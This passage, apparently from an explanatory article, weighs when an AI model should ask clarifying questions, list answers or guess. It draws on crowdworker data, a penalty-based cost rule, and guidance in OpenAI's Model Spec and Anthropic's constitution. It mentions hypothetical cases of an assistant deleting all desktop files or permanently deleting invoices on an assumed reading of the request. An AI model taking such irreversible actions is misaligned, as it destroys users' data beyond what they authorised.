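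In 82 per cent of the cases where the types differed, the workers had found different passages, so most of this disagreement doesn't reflect different attitudes to ambiguity. Only about 4 per cent of all comparable pairs (0.23 × 0.18) had the same evidence but different types.

The labels also don't always separate guessing from listing. When a user asked who PepsiCo's major competitor was, one worker asked whether the user meant drinks or snacks. The other named Coca-Cola for drinks and Kraft Foods for snacks. That reply is a short list, but it counted as a direct answer, as a guess would have.

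When the workers asked, it was usually because a full answer would have been long. Wu and colleagues examined 100 clarifying questions and found that 86 followed a search that produced too many answers or a very long one. Workers were also less likely to ask if their side's previous message had been a question (7.6 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent otherwise). Both patterns fit the cost rule if a second question in a row annoys users more than the first. However, the workers earned bonuses for comprehensive replies, which may have led them to list more and ask less.

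### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. One of its rules, as listed in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This rule is a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users can change guidelines such as those on style without giving an explicit instruction. If that also applies to the rule on clarifying questions, a manager who keeps ignoring the model's questions should start to receive fewer, much as if she had raised α.

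OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more emphasis on stakes than the reward used by Berant and colleagues does. In one of its examples of risk, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The principles for agents, added in September 2025, also favour reversible actions and require the user's explicit or implicit agreement on what the agent may do and spend.

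OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions of the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries mention no change to the guidance on assumptions or clarifying questions, though both revisions included smaller edits that the notes don't describe.

In *Claude's Constitution*, a similar document from Claude's developer, Anthropic, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For "Report last quarter's sales", printing every transaction would be too literal, and rewriting the company's sales strategy would be too liberal. This principle helps decide which readings are reasonable, but all three of the manager's readings are, so it doesn't settle whether she should get one figure, three figures or a question.

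Anthropic and OpenAI both have reservations about mechanical rules. When Anthropic published its constitution, it acknowledged that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test. But it argued that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, and that models generalise better if they understand the reasons behind the rules. OpenAI similarly gives its models considerations for controlling side effects, such as avoiding irreversible actions, to balance against finishing the task quickly.

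The cost rule has the strengths and weaknesses that Anthropic describes. Anyone who knows the penalties and probabilities can check whether the assistant chose correctly, which they couldn't do if the instruction were to act "as appropriate". But an assistant trained on the reward above would have no reason to treat a permanent deletion differently from a wrong date in a quiz. The written guidance addresses such deletions directly.

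The guidance is too imprecise to determine whether the assistant should list two periods, list three or ask when these options score 78, 76 and 75, but the manager would barely notice the difference. With the invoices, the gap between asking and permanently deleting them is 75 points, so even a rough instruction to ask before irreversible actions gives the right result. A numerical rule is more useful for frequent, low-stakes requests, where small improvements add up and developers can estimate the penalties from how users respond.
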